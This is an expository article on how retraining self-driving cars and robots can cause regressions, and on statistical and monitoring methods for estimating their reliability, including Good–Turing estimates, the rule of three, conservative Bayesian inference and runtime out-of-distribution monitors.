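*Catastrophic forgetting* is a severe loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data without enough of the old. *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes this loss, which affects earlier tasks in a sequence, from update regression, which affects the same task after an update. Retraining a self-driving car on dark traffic signals can cause either, because driving is one task with thousands of conditions.

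The usual defence is replay, which here means mixing old training data with the new, not feeding recordings to a release under test. In the toy model, adding the washed-out green lamp to the training set would also push w₂ down. With w₁ at 1.0 and w₂ at −1.0, that lamp scores 0.4 and the car drives on, while the dark signal still scores 1.0. Replay protects behaviour only in conditions that the old data cover, so it would not have helped if nobody had kept a recording of low sun.

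*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that supports vehicles but does not drive them. The system flags anomalies in the processor and memory use of seven backend services in an automated parking test bed. Its F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.69. After a software update changed what normal operation looked like, the score fell to 0.52. The researchers then retrained the system with batches of 60% new and 40% old data. The score on new data recovered to 0.65, and the score on old data ended at 0.69.

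That result is consistent with replay preventing forgetting but doesn't prove it, because the study included no retraining run without the old data for comparison. The study also covers only one software update and uses known labels in place of a human expert. A steady average on old data can also hide negative flips, just as steady accuracy can.

The amount of training matters too. *CriticalScenes* (2026) fine-tuned driving planners on 100 generated dangerous scenarios. It tested them separately on 20 others, from source scenes not used in the fine-tuning, and on a standard set of normal driving. One planner's closed-loop performance peaked after two passes through the data and then got worse. A team that uses such results to decide when to stop training needs fresh scenarios for the final test, since the first set has already influenced that decision.

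### Better components, worse driving

Engineers tune the parts of a driving system to compensate for one another's faults. Suppose a predictor has long exaggerated the chance that a parked van will pull out. To stop the car braking for every van, engineers set the planner to ignore any predicted chance below 60%. A retrained predictor then gives accurate figures. It assigns a 40% chance to vans that pull out 40% of the time, so the planner ignores them. Although the predictor has improved by every measure of prediction, the car now hits vans. The school bus recall involved a similar interaction between a new prediction method and an old rule about moving out of the way.

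Freezing part of a system during retraining does not always preserve that part's behaviour. *DriveAnchor* has a module that steers candidate paths towards a requested corridor, and the last training stage freezes the parameters that only this module uses. But the module shares another layer with the part still being trained, so its behaviour can change.

A large gain in one component may also do little for the whole system. The same retraining cut the share of candidate paths that soon hit a static object from 27.22% to 2.94% in a separate set of 10,000 scenarios, but the closed-loop pass rate rose by only about one percentage point. One likely reason is that a later stage already discarded most of the colliding candidates.

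Offline scores can even improve while driving gets worse. Open-loop training and testing use recorded scenes, so a model's mistakes never affect what it sees next. In use, a small steering error puts the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next error is more likely. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares open-loop and closed-loop training on AutoVLA, a model that turns camera images and text into driving actions. After further open-loop training, its pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop tests rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. Closed-loop training brought it down to 12.3%.

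Training on recoveries also has limits. *LaWanle* (2026) fine-tuned a driving model, partly on examples of recovering after being pushed off course. The model got better at handling artificial pushes, but not at turns where its own driving caused the error. In 57 simulated turns, the fine-tuned versions left the road 6 to 11 times and the control left it once, although their overall pass rates did not clearly differ.

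Whether engineers notice such a change depends on the test oracle. Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot at gaps of measured width, some too narrow to pass. The original robot stopped at the gaps that were too narrow in one of three types of aisle. Two fine-tuned versions passed cleanly through more of the gaps that were wide enough, but no longer stopped at any that were too narrow. An oracle that counts only clean passes would record an improvement. Bulat and colleagues instead average the rate of clean passes at gaps that are wide enough and the rate of stops at gaps that are too narrow, so a robot that always goes or always stops scores at most one half.

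### A gate for retrained robot skills

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tested a way to keep regressions out of service. Separately trained skill modules control their simulated robot, which uses two arms to put a peg in a hole. After each round of training, a "gate" runs the candidate version and the current one on 30 fresh episodes each. The gate accepts the candidate if the candidate's average reward is no more than 10% below the current version's.

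The researchers ran the experiment with four random seeds and deliberately damaged three candidates in each run by adding noise to their parameters. The gate blocked all twelve. They acknowledge that this was almost inevitable, because the noise they chose reduced reward by between 16% and 36%, well over the 10% limit. Without the gate, the damaged versions went into service and reward fell by 14.5% on average.

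Operators can learn more from how often the gate also rejected candidates that nobody had damaged. It rejected 22.5% of them, and the rate varied from 0% to 50% between seeds. Some of those candidates may really have been worse, since ordinary training can cause regressions too, but there is no way to tell from the experiment how many.

Qin and colleagues also tried rollback, which puts every candidate into service and restores the previous version if reward falls more than 15% below its recent level. It caught nine of the twelve damaged versions. The three it missed were all in one run, where the losses stayed under the limit. A robot in a simulator loses only some reward when damage is caught late, but a robotaxi operator would discover the regression while the cars were driving on public roads.

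Parameter noise tends to make a module worse in all conditions, whereas retraining often spoils one narrow condition and improves the rest. A gate that compares average reward would probably accept such a retrained module. If the spoiled condition occurs in one episode in a hundred, a test of 30 random episodes has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of not including it. An operator could add a fixed set of scenarios for known conditions and set a limit for each, though more limits would mean more false rejections.

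### When the test harness changes

Comparing releases case by case assumes that the test has stayed the same. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the test changes. They tested learned world models, which predict how a scene will develop and can be used in driving simulators and robot planners. Each of their 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with one that shows something impossible, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The model should rate the possible video as more plausible. They ran every test in four configurations that gave the model different numbers of video frames, and counted how many of the four verdicts were right.

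Researchers kept one model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, unchanged and altered only the harness, the code that feeds in the videos and calculates the scores. While auditing that code, they had found that it wrongly included empty padding values in an average. Correcting this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, a change that would be easy to miss on a dashboard. But the results of 11 tests changed category, and three of those tests went from right in all four configurations to wrong in all four.

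A deliberate change to the scoring then raised accuracy to 51.1%, although the number of tests with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because it excluded tests that split two against two, and there were more of those after the change. 214 tests changed category, and 114 of them got worse. A check for negative flips based on the majority verdict would have missed 43 of the 114, such as tests that went from four correct verdicts to three.

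V-JEPA 2 performs at about chance level on this benchmark, so its verdicts may change more easily than those of a stronger model. Huo and colleagues also devised their check after seeing both harness changes, so its ability to detect other faults is untested. Regardless of how often such faults occur, engineers who update the simulator or the scoring code between releases need to run the old release again on the updated version. Otherwise they may blame the retrained model for a flip that the harness caused, or miss a real regression hidden by a harness change.

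## Theory: how much remains unseen and how far old evidence carries over

A count of negative flips gives every test case the same weight, although a car may meet one condition every day and another once in ten years. To judge how retraining has changed risk, engineers need to weight each condition by how often the car meets it.

### Risk as a sum over conditions

Suppose an operator divides everything its cars meet into kinds of condition, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The risk per encounter is then

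risk = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + e₃p₃ + …

Here e is a condition's exposure, its share of all encounters, and p is the probability that the release fails when it meets that condition. If some failures do more harm than others, each term also needs a factor for severity.

Retraining can change any of the p values. A power cut, a new season or a move to another city changes the e values. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore describes an operating environment as a probability distribution over scenarios. Winter and summer in one city may contain much the same scenarios, but in different proportions.

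The table uses invented numbers for a fleet that crosses a million intersections in a month.

| Condition | Encounters | Old release: chance of failure | Retrained release: chance of failure | Expected failures, old | Expected failures, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signal | 989,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Low sun on the lamp | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
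| Dark signal | 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | | 7 | 12 |

Retraining made the cars five times better at handling dark signals but raised the total number of failures. But in a month with power cuts, when 2,000 of the million signals are dark, the old release would fail about 102 times and the retrained one about 31 times. The retrained release is safer only if more than about 225 signals in a million are dark, so a change in how many are dark can reverse the comparison even if the software stays the same.

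### How often the next encounter is of a new kind

Some kinds are missing from any such table because no car has met them yet. The operator cannot measure how a release would handle them, but it can use its log to estimate how often they will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

Assume that encounters are independent and that each has probability eᵢ of being of kind i.

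1. After n encounters, the next one is new if it is of some kind i that all n missed. The chance of this is the sum over all kinds of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)ⁿ.

2. Now take a log of n + 1 encounters. Kind i appears in it exactly once if one encounter is of that kind and the other n are not. Any of the n + 1 could be the one, so the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of (n + 1)eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)ⁿ.

3. The second sum is n + 1 times the first. Dividing it by the number of encounters gives the chance of something new:

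chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all encounters

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the same identity and notes that the simple ratio estimates the chance as it was one encounter earlier. The difference is negligible in a long log.

Suppose the log holds 20,000 encounters and 60 kinds appear in it exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is about 60 / 20,000, or 0.3%. A fleet that logs 5,000 encounters a week should have about 15 encounters of unseen kinds in the coming week, and gradually fewer after that. If the release mishandles one in ten of these, it will fail on one or two a week. The estimate is rough because the count of 60 could easily have been 50 or 70 by chance.

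It also depends on how finely the operator divides conditions into kinds. The same 20,000 encounters could give any of these results:

| What defines a kind | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new | New ones per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of signal fault | 2 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Fault, light and road surface | 60 | 0.3% | 15 |
| The same, plus the positions of other road users | 3,000 | 15% | 750 |
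| Exact position and speed of everything | 20,000 | 100% | 5,000 |

A good division groups encounters that the car is likely to handle alike, and choosing one is more a problem of description than of statistics. Dividing encounters as finely as possible makes every one unique and the estimate useless. Under the coarsest division, a dark signal on a wet road at dusk counts as familiar because a car once met a dark signal at noon. An operator could make its unseen share look small just by merging kinds, so a percentage means little without the list of kinds used to calculate it.

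One example of a kind may be too few to train or test on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. It uses the general Good–Turing formula, set out in *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), in which kinds seen exactly k times make up about (k + 1) × (number of kinds seen k + 1 times) / n of future encounters. If the log also contains 35 kinds seen twice and 25 seen three times, then kinds with fewer than three examples make up (60 + 2 × 35 + 3 × 25) / 20,000, or about 1%, of future encounters.

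Power cuts violate the assumption that encounters are independent. Dark signals enter the log dozens at a time, so they never count as a kind seen only once, and the estimate is too low. Counting each power cut as a single encounter reduces the error.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Good–Turing estimates the share of encounters that will be new, but not how many new kinds make up that share. The number of kinds determines how much an operator gains by fixing failures as they appear. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, compared two imaginary cases in which a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once in a million miles.

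In one case there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each kind appears about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. In another case there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing then reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a distribution like the second could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing ineffective.

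Both cases are hypothetical, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the slides. An operator could check which case its own record resembles by applying Good–Turing to the surprises alone. After 100 million miles, it would have about 100 surprises in either case. In the first case, around 37 of them would be of kinds seen only once, so the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be about 37%, compared with close to 100% in the second. Real roads probably mix common and very rare surprises, but a figure that stays near 100% as the miles accumulate would support Koopman's worry.

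There is some evidence of heavy tails in traffic. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that one formula with one or two parameters fits how human and automated driving varies, including rare and dangerous deviations. Under such a power law, extreme deviations are much more common than under a bell curve. But the formula describes the size of deviations, not the number of kinds of condition, so it cannot be used to tell whether the number of surprises is closer to 100 or to 100,000.

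A stronger reply to Koopman's arithmetic is that it assumes each fix removes only one surprise. A network that learns from one oddly shaped trailer may handle many others. If each of the 1,000 surprises found in the second case led to a fix that also removed 49 related ones, half of the 100,000 would be gone and the distance between surprises would double to two million miles. Koopman also expects generalizing from observed data to help. How many related surprises a fix removes has to be measured, and retraining can also harm performance beyond the case being fixed.

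When a car meets a surprise that nobody has fixed, it can also stop safely or ask a person for help. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" but wants the industry to take its effectiveness seriously. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin and the queue of requests in San Francisco are two reasons to test the remote assistants along with the cars.

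### What a run of passes proves

After an operator collects data on a new condition and retrains on it, the new release may pass every test of that condition. The *rule of three* gives the largest failure probability reasonably consistent with that result.

If the release fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, set that chance to 5%:

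(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 passes at dark signals with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A release that failed at one dark signal in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes with no failures. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often vehicles meet dark signals. At 100 dark signals per million intersections, a 1% failure rate means one failure per million intersections, but during the month of power cuts it means 20.

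The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this release has a failure rate below 1%. That probability depends on what the assessor believed before the tests.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this kind of reasoning to whole vehicles. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

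Operators have since grown enough to make such distances practical. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by 2026, and a fleet driving two million miles a week covers 275 million in under three years. The harder problem is that the calculation assumes the system and its use stay the same throughout, and no release lasts that long. An operator that replaces its software every eight weeks at this pace drives 16 million miles on each release. If a release has no fatalities over that distance, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its fatality rate at one per 5.3 million miles, about 17 times the human rate.

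### When 300 runs are worth ten

Simulation can produce 300 runs in an afternoon, but the runs are seldom independent. Suppose engineers take ten recordings of dark traffic signals and make 30 variants of each by changing the van's speed and the rain. The variants of one recording share a street layout, a camera view and much of the traffic. If the release handles one variant, it will probably handle the next, so the second pass adds little evidence.

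A standard formula from survey statistics roughly estimates how much information is lost when runs share a recording. With m runs per recording and a correlation r between their outcomes, n runs in total provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent runs.

| Correlation within a recording | 300 runs are worth | 95% upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
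| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Once the correlation is high, adding variants hardly helps, but adding recordings from other intersections and power cuts does. Even the figure in the last row is too optimistic if the simulator draws every unlit lamp wrongly, because all 300 runs then share that error.

Engineers rarely know the correlation between test results, and a series of passes contains little information about it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore includes the assessor's doubt about independence in the reliability calculation.

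Data from real driving have the same weakness. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a runtime monitor that repeatedly decides whether to intervene or let the car proceed. They note that successive decisions are at best approximately independent. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish between these two kinds of error. They find that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

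### Full credit, no credit or part credit

An operator usually has far more evidence about its old release than about a new one. Counting the old miles in full toward the new release is sound only if the new release is certainly no worse. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before August 2025, yet a new release then made them pass school buses.

At the other extreme, evidence from earlier versions does not count at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes roughly this position, holding that tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. The rule is safe and simple, but it discards useful information, and under it, driving alone cannot support claims about very rare events when releases are frequent.

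*Conservative Bayesian inference* gives partial credit for old evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests, and revises it using the results. When there have been few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. In the conservative version, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then take the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

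Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor who begins 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who begins only 10% confident needs 476 million. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, so evidence from before the road tests has to justify that belief.

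### Replacing a system by one thought to be better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended the method to an old system, A, and its replacement, B. One of their examples is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They assume that A and B do the same job in the same environment, and that B has passed a series of independent tests representative of its use. The assessor has some belief about A's failure probability and a stated confidence that B's is no higher, but assumes nothing else about B.

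Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that B is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of B is about 11%, because the assessor's doubts allow for the possibility that B always fails. Ten passes reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 passes to 0.104%. After 10,000 passes it is 0.1%, and more testing cannot reduce it further.

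That floor is A's own bound, because B could be exactly as good as A, and A could fail as often as once in 1,000. To get below the floor, the assessor needs a stronger belief about A. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that A has no faults, 10,000 passes lower B's figure to about 0.004%. Such a belief may be defensible for a simple shutdown device, but it is hard to defend for a learned driving system.

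Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using everything known about A's failure probability as the prior for B, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. This prior is too optimistic because where A might have been terrible, B might be mediocre, and a mediocre system passes many more tests before it fails one.

### How a small doubt limits the claim

For cars, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much driving a new release needs after the old one has completed its 69 million fatality-free miles. As before, the assessor starts 90% confident that the old release is a hundred times safer than human drivers and wants 95% confidence that the new one is at least as safe as humans. The required distance depends on the chance that the new release is worse than the old.

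| Chance that the new release is worse | Highest confidence that old miles alone can support | Further fatality-free miles needed from the new release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 19 million |
| 5% | 94.4% | 72 million |
| 20% | 77.8% | About 170 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the mileages for 0, 1% and 20%, and the other entries follow from their formula. The ceiling in the middle column is 1 − d/0.9, where d is the chance that the new release is worse and 0.9 is the initial confidence in the old one. Old miles can rule out that the old release was bad, but no number of them can rule out that retraining broke something. Beyond a certain point, extra old miles increase the driving that the new release needs, because a near-perfect predecessor makes "no worse than the old one" a harder standard.

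With a doubt of 5%, the new release needs 72 million miles, slightly more than the 69 million it would need if the assessor ignored the old release and began 90% confident in the new one. Zhao and colleagues discuss this apparent paradox for the 20% case. The assessor started with strong confidence in the old release's safety, but has only a comparison with that release to support the new one. Separate evidence about the new release, such as tests on held-out conditions, could therefore be worth more than a longer record for the old one.

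Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on the belief that a new system is no worse. An operator could base a first estimate on its own history. If four of its last 80 releases turned out worse overall than the ones they replaced, a doubt of about 5% is reasonable. A better score for one component is only weak evidence that the whole release is no worse.

The same mathematics applies when the software stays fixed and the environment changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven through winter and now faces summer, when the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, in which case 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to later work, so this result does not carry over to a retrained car.

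A belief that the new environment is no harder can also be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers made this mistake when they reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, and the first Ariane 5 was lost.

### Building confidence from safe operation

The calculations so far concern a failure rate, which takes enormous mileages to establish. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, set the more modest goal of estimating the chance of getting through a limited period without any mishap. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a precedent in aircraft certification, an argument in which evidence gathered before certification need only justify the first six months of flying with a small fleet. Experience from those months then helps to justify the next six with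 a larger fleet.

Bishop and colleagues start from a prior probability that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap. They then calculate the worst-case chance of a mishap over a future distance, given that the system has already travelled some distance without one. A badly flawed system would probably have crashed already, and a slightly flawed one will probably not crash soon, so the worst case is a system somewhere between the two.

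With this prior, the result depends only on the ratio of future to past driving. An assessor who starts 92% confident that the system is free of such faults can be 95% confident of no mishaps in the next stretch of driving, if that stretch is at most five times as long as the past one. Bishop and colleagues call this stretch the *confidence horizon*. The assessor needs only 82% prior confidence for a stretch as long as the past one, but 95% for one 100 times as long, in which case the past driving has added almost nothing to that confidence.

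A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If an operator adds cars at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so a horizon of five times the past mileage lasts √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the past period. One year without a mishap is therefore evidence for roughly the next year and a half.

The same arithmetic applies to a staged release. Suppose an operator with 92% prior confidence puts a new release on 5% of its cars for a week and sees no mishap. At a ratio of five, this supports a quarter of a week of driving by the whole fleet, or less than two days, so a small first stage justifies only a small next step. The safety of the first stage also depends on the prior confidence, and other people on the road bear the risk if that confidence was misplaced.

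Bishop and colleagues consider the method best suited to machines that do a limited job in a controlled place, such as trucks in a mine, where operators avoid changing critical software. They do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a robotaxi is free of faults. A very low bound on its mishap rate can be used instead, but only for a short early period. A single mishap removes all the confidence the method has built up.

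Frequent retraining is a further difficulty because the model assumes that the mishap probability stays the same from past to future. An operator could carry the old mileage over if it had convincing evidence that each new release was no worse than the last. Bishop and colleagues caution against assuming this of learned systems, where repeated repairs might make the failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement.

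## Controlled experiments: can runtime monitors find the conditions worth collecting?

Engineers can retrain and test a system only on conditions that have been detected and saved, and runtime monitors do most of the detecting. Researchers have tested several kinds of monitor, mainly in simulators and on small robots, and usually to learn whether a monitor could warn a vehicle in time to stop. Timing matters less when the goal is to collect conditions, because an alarm that comes too late to prevent a failure can still save a recording of it, but collecting adds work because someone has to review what the monitor saves.

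### Checks on the permitted conditions

An ODD monitor compares measured quantities, such as the time of day or the brightness of the camera image, with fixed limits. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes such checks for a neural network that guides a taxiing uncrewed aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing.

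Its developers had trained it only on images taken at 9 in the morning. In a flight simulator it worked well until about 2 pm, when the aircraft's shadow on the runway began to degrade its performance. He and Schumann therefore wrote a rule that permits operation only between 9 am and 2:30 pm, and added limits on fog and image brightness. Even this simple time limit is debatable, since it allows half an hour of operation after performance starts to drop. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, an earlier analysis by He, Schumann and Yu, found the system satisfactory only until about 1 pm.

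A limit can also be too crude. He and colleagues simulated dirt on the camera lens and found that it did no harm over much of the image but could cause failure near the horizon or close to the front wheel. Raising an alarm for any dirt would produce many false alarms, so their monitor compares the dirt's position with a map of the sensitive regions.

ODD checks miss any condition that nobody thought to list, such as the dark traffic signal.

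### Distance and reconstruction error

Out-of-distribution monitors need no list. One type converts each camera image into a feature vector, a short series of numbers that summarises its content, and measures how far that vector lies from those of the training images:

d(x) = average distance from z(x) to its k nearest training vectors; alarm if d(x) > θ

Here x is the image, z(x) is its feature vector and θ is the threshold. Suppose the two features are how unlit a lamp looks and how green it looks, k is 2 and θ is 0.3. The nearest training images are green lamps at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8). Another green lamp at (0.1, 0.8) is 0.1 from each, so the monitor raises no alarm. A dark signal at (1.0, 0.0) is 1.27 from one and 1.13 from the other. The average of 1.20 is above θ, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor misses anything its features leave out. If they summarise the whole street,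 one unlit lamp may barely change the vector.

Another type of monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. An autoencoder trained on ordinary driving reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels serves as a novelty score.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) tested both types in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, an early study that later work often uses for comparison. Their tool, SelfOracle, fits a statistical curve to the autoencoder's scores in normal driving and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of those scores, such as 5%, lies above it. The researchers ran 72 simulations with three driving networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and with added darkness, rain, snow or fog. The monitor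 had to raise an alarm during a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. For comparison, they rebuilt the distance monitor from an older tool, DeepRoad.

| Monitor | Intended false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Correct alarms, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
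| Autoencoder (variational) | 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| Autoencoder (variational) | 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| Distance (DeepRoad) | 5% | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 12% |
| Distance (DeepRoad) | 1% | 21% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 11% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77% detection rate, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that threshold. The false alarm rate more than doubled in altered weather and light, because the monitor also flagged rain that the car could handle. Some failures were predictable six seconds ahead, although Stocco and colleagues caution that their simulations made the weather worse gradually, which may have made failures easier to predict.

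### Disagreement and altered inputs

Monitors can also look for signs of uncertainty in the driving network itself. An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task from different starting points, and the monitor raises an alarm when their steering commands differ widely. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it trains only one network, then runs it several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Both methods can miss errors that come from the training data. If no training image showed a dark signal, for example, all the networks in an ensemble may output the same command to continue, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

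A metamorphic check changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. A mirror image of the road, for example, should reverse the steering command. If the network steers 10° left on the original and 10° right on the mirror image, the score is zero. If it steers only 2° right instead, the score is 8.

In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) compared these methods on a small four-wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. They set each threshold 10% above the highest score from seven normal laps. They then caused failures by corrupting the camera image, changing the surroundings (for instance with an obstacle or a flashlight) or using driving networks with training faults. A separate set of recordings contained milder versions of the same changes, which the robot handled without leaving the track. The table gives the share of recordings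 on each of two circuits that set off an alarm.

| Monitor | Normal laps | Corrupted image | Changed surroundings | Faulty network | Harmless changes (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 0%, 10% | 35%, 65% | 44%, 56% | 100%, 100% | 8–53% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 7%, 3% | 31%, 37% | 11%, 11% | 53%, 33% | 0–43% |
| Dropout, 16 runs | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% | 0% |
| Best SelfOracle autoencoder | 0%, 0% | 17%, 27% | 18%, 11% | 12%, 9% | 1–20% |

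The mirror check found the most failures but also raised the most alarms about harmless changes. The results for changed surroundings come from only nine recordings per circuit. Autoencoders did badly when the network was faulty because they use only the camera image, which was normal.

The ranking changed when Ayerdi and colleagues repeated the comparison in a driving simulator. There, a variational autoencoder caught every failure caused by weather or darkness, while the mirror check caught 54%. On the robot, the same type of autoencoder had caught at most 10% of any kind of failure. An operator therefore has to test candidate monitors on its own vehicles rather than choose one from published rankings.

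Metamorphic checks also depend on the task. Mirroring works for following a lane on an empty track, but on a public street it would put traffic on the wrong side of the road. The mirror check needs only one extra run of the driving network. On the robot, the ensemble and dropout monitors took longer than the tenth of a second between camera images.

### Safety rules in temporal logic

Safety rules describe behaviour that should never occur, however familiar the scene. Temporal logic lets engineers state such rules with exact times. One of He and Schumann's rules for the taxiing aircraft is, in slightly simplified notation:

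¬H[10 s](cte > θ ∧ he > 0)

The symbol H[10 s] means "throughout the last 10 seconds", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The variable cte is the aircraft's distance to the right of the centre line, and he is its heading error, which is positive when the aircraft points to the right. The aircraft must not spend 10 seconds continuously more than θ to the right of the line while pointing further right. If θ is 3 metres, an aircraft that is 4 metres to the right and points 2° right for 10 seconds breaks the rule. If it points left for one second during that time, the count starts again.

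The delay prevents alarms about brief errors that the steering would correct anyway. He and colleagues also suggest counting short deviations and allowing, for example, no more than three in 20 seconds. A test engineer may want to record even the deviations allowed under such rules, since they could become failures in a new release.

The weakness of these rules is that their inputs can be wrong. If the neural network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the centre line, the rule does not detect the error. He and Schumann include a separate navigation source such as GPS for this reason, though they do not treat its measurements as verified. Neither paper reports detection or false alarm rates, so they show how to write and run such rules but not how well the rules find failures.

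### Recent studies of driving and robots

A car's predictions provide another check. The software forecasts where a van will be in a few seconds, and the van's actual path then reveals the error without anyone labelling the data. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a monitor that accumulates these errors over time, so a run of moderate errors can set off an alarm as well as one large one. It reports an average delay of 8.2 time steps when the monitor was given the pattern of errors to expect after a change, and 12.4 steps without it, which is the realistic case for a new condition. Without that information, the chance that a changed case scored higher than an unchanged one also fell from 95% to 89.5%, while the false alarm rate stayed stable.

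Operators can shorten the detection delay by accepting more false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central choice in designing such a monitor. Prediction errors reveal surprising behaviour by other road users, but a car can predict the traffic perfectly and still drive through an unlit traffic light without stopping.

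For robots controlled by vision-language-action models, *RESCUE* (2026) found that a monitor could rank failures well without providing a usable alarm. One learned monitor ranked failures well, but its false alarm rate averaged 26.5% against a target of 5%. A monitor based on disagreement between repeated outputs of another model had a false alarm rate of 2.3%. When the robot carried on after an alarm, each monitor raised its alarm too late to save the task in more than half of the relevant episodes. Randomly timed alarms were often too late as well, because the last chance to save the task tended to come early.

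That study also found a flaw in a common way of scoring monitors. All 262 failures in its data were episodes that timed out at 220 steps, so a monitor could score well by responding to long episodes, without detecting anything about the failure.

### Why a good detector still floods the reviewers

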